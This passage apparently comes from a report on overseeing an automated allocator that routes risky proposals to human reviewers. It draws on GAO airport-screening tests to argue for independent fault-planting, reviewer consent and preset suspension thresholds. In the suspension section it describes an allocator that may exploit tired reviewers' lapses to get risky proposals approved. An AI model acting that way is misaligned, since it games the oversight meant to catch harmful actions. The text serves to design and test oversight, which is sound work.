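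GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, shows that tests can be unreliable when organisations run their own. Nearly 14 per cent of airports submitted no 2013 data on how screeners responded to fake threat images projected onto their X-ray screens. In separate covert tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse when an outside contractor ran the tests than when local staff did. Officials had struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. An allocator's vendor, or a manager whose bonus depends on throughput, should therefore not plant the faults or choose which results to report.

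Staff should know that the organisation plants faults, roughly how often and what it does with the results, but not which cases contain them. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that the airport monitored their detection this way. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which gives them a reason to look for the planted faults. Mou and colleagues recommend using records of an expert's accuracy only to decide who should handle a case. An employer who agrees to this limit with staff beforehand is likely to get more honest data, even where privacy law permits wider use.

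Reviewers also have to consent to the randomised timing, since it changes when they work. During the test, nobody should receive risky cases beyond the normal fatigue limits, and a rested colleague should recheck any risky case that a tired reviewer handles.

### When to suspend the allocator

If an unusual number of risky cases reach tired people, the organisation should investigate before restricting the allocator, because a demand peak may explain the pattern. It should stop the allocator from choosing when requests go out and who receives them if it has either of two stronger findings. One is that more faults get through under the allocator's timing than under the simple rule, by more than chance would explain. The other is that the allocator's score falls and true outcomes improve when it loses information about reviewers. The organisation doesn't have to prove intent. It can keep the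 machine's proposals and send them to rested people on a fixed timetable while developers correct the objective.

If reviewers stop very few dangerous proposals late in a session, say 5 per cent, the organisation should no longer count their late-session approvals as a safeguard, even if the allocator isn't exploiting their lapses. It should hold high-risk actions until a rested person or a separate check has examined them. Fixing the allocator's objective would not make those approvals more reliable.

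The organisation should set these thresholds before it sees any results and give the decision to someone whose targets don't depend on the allocator's output. In US airports, a screener who fails a covert test must leave that duty at once and complete retraining before returning. Similarly, an allocator that fails should lose control of the timing until its developers have corrected it and repeated the failed test with new seeded faults.
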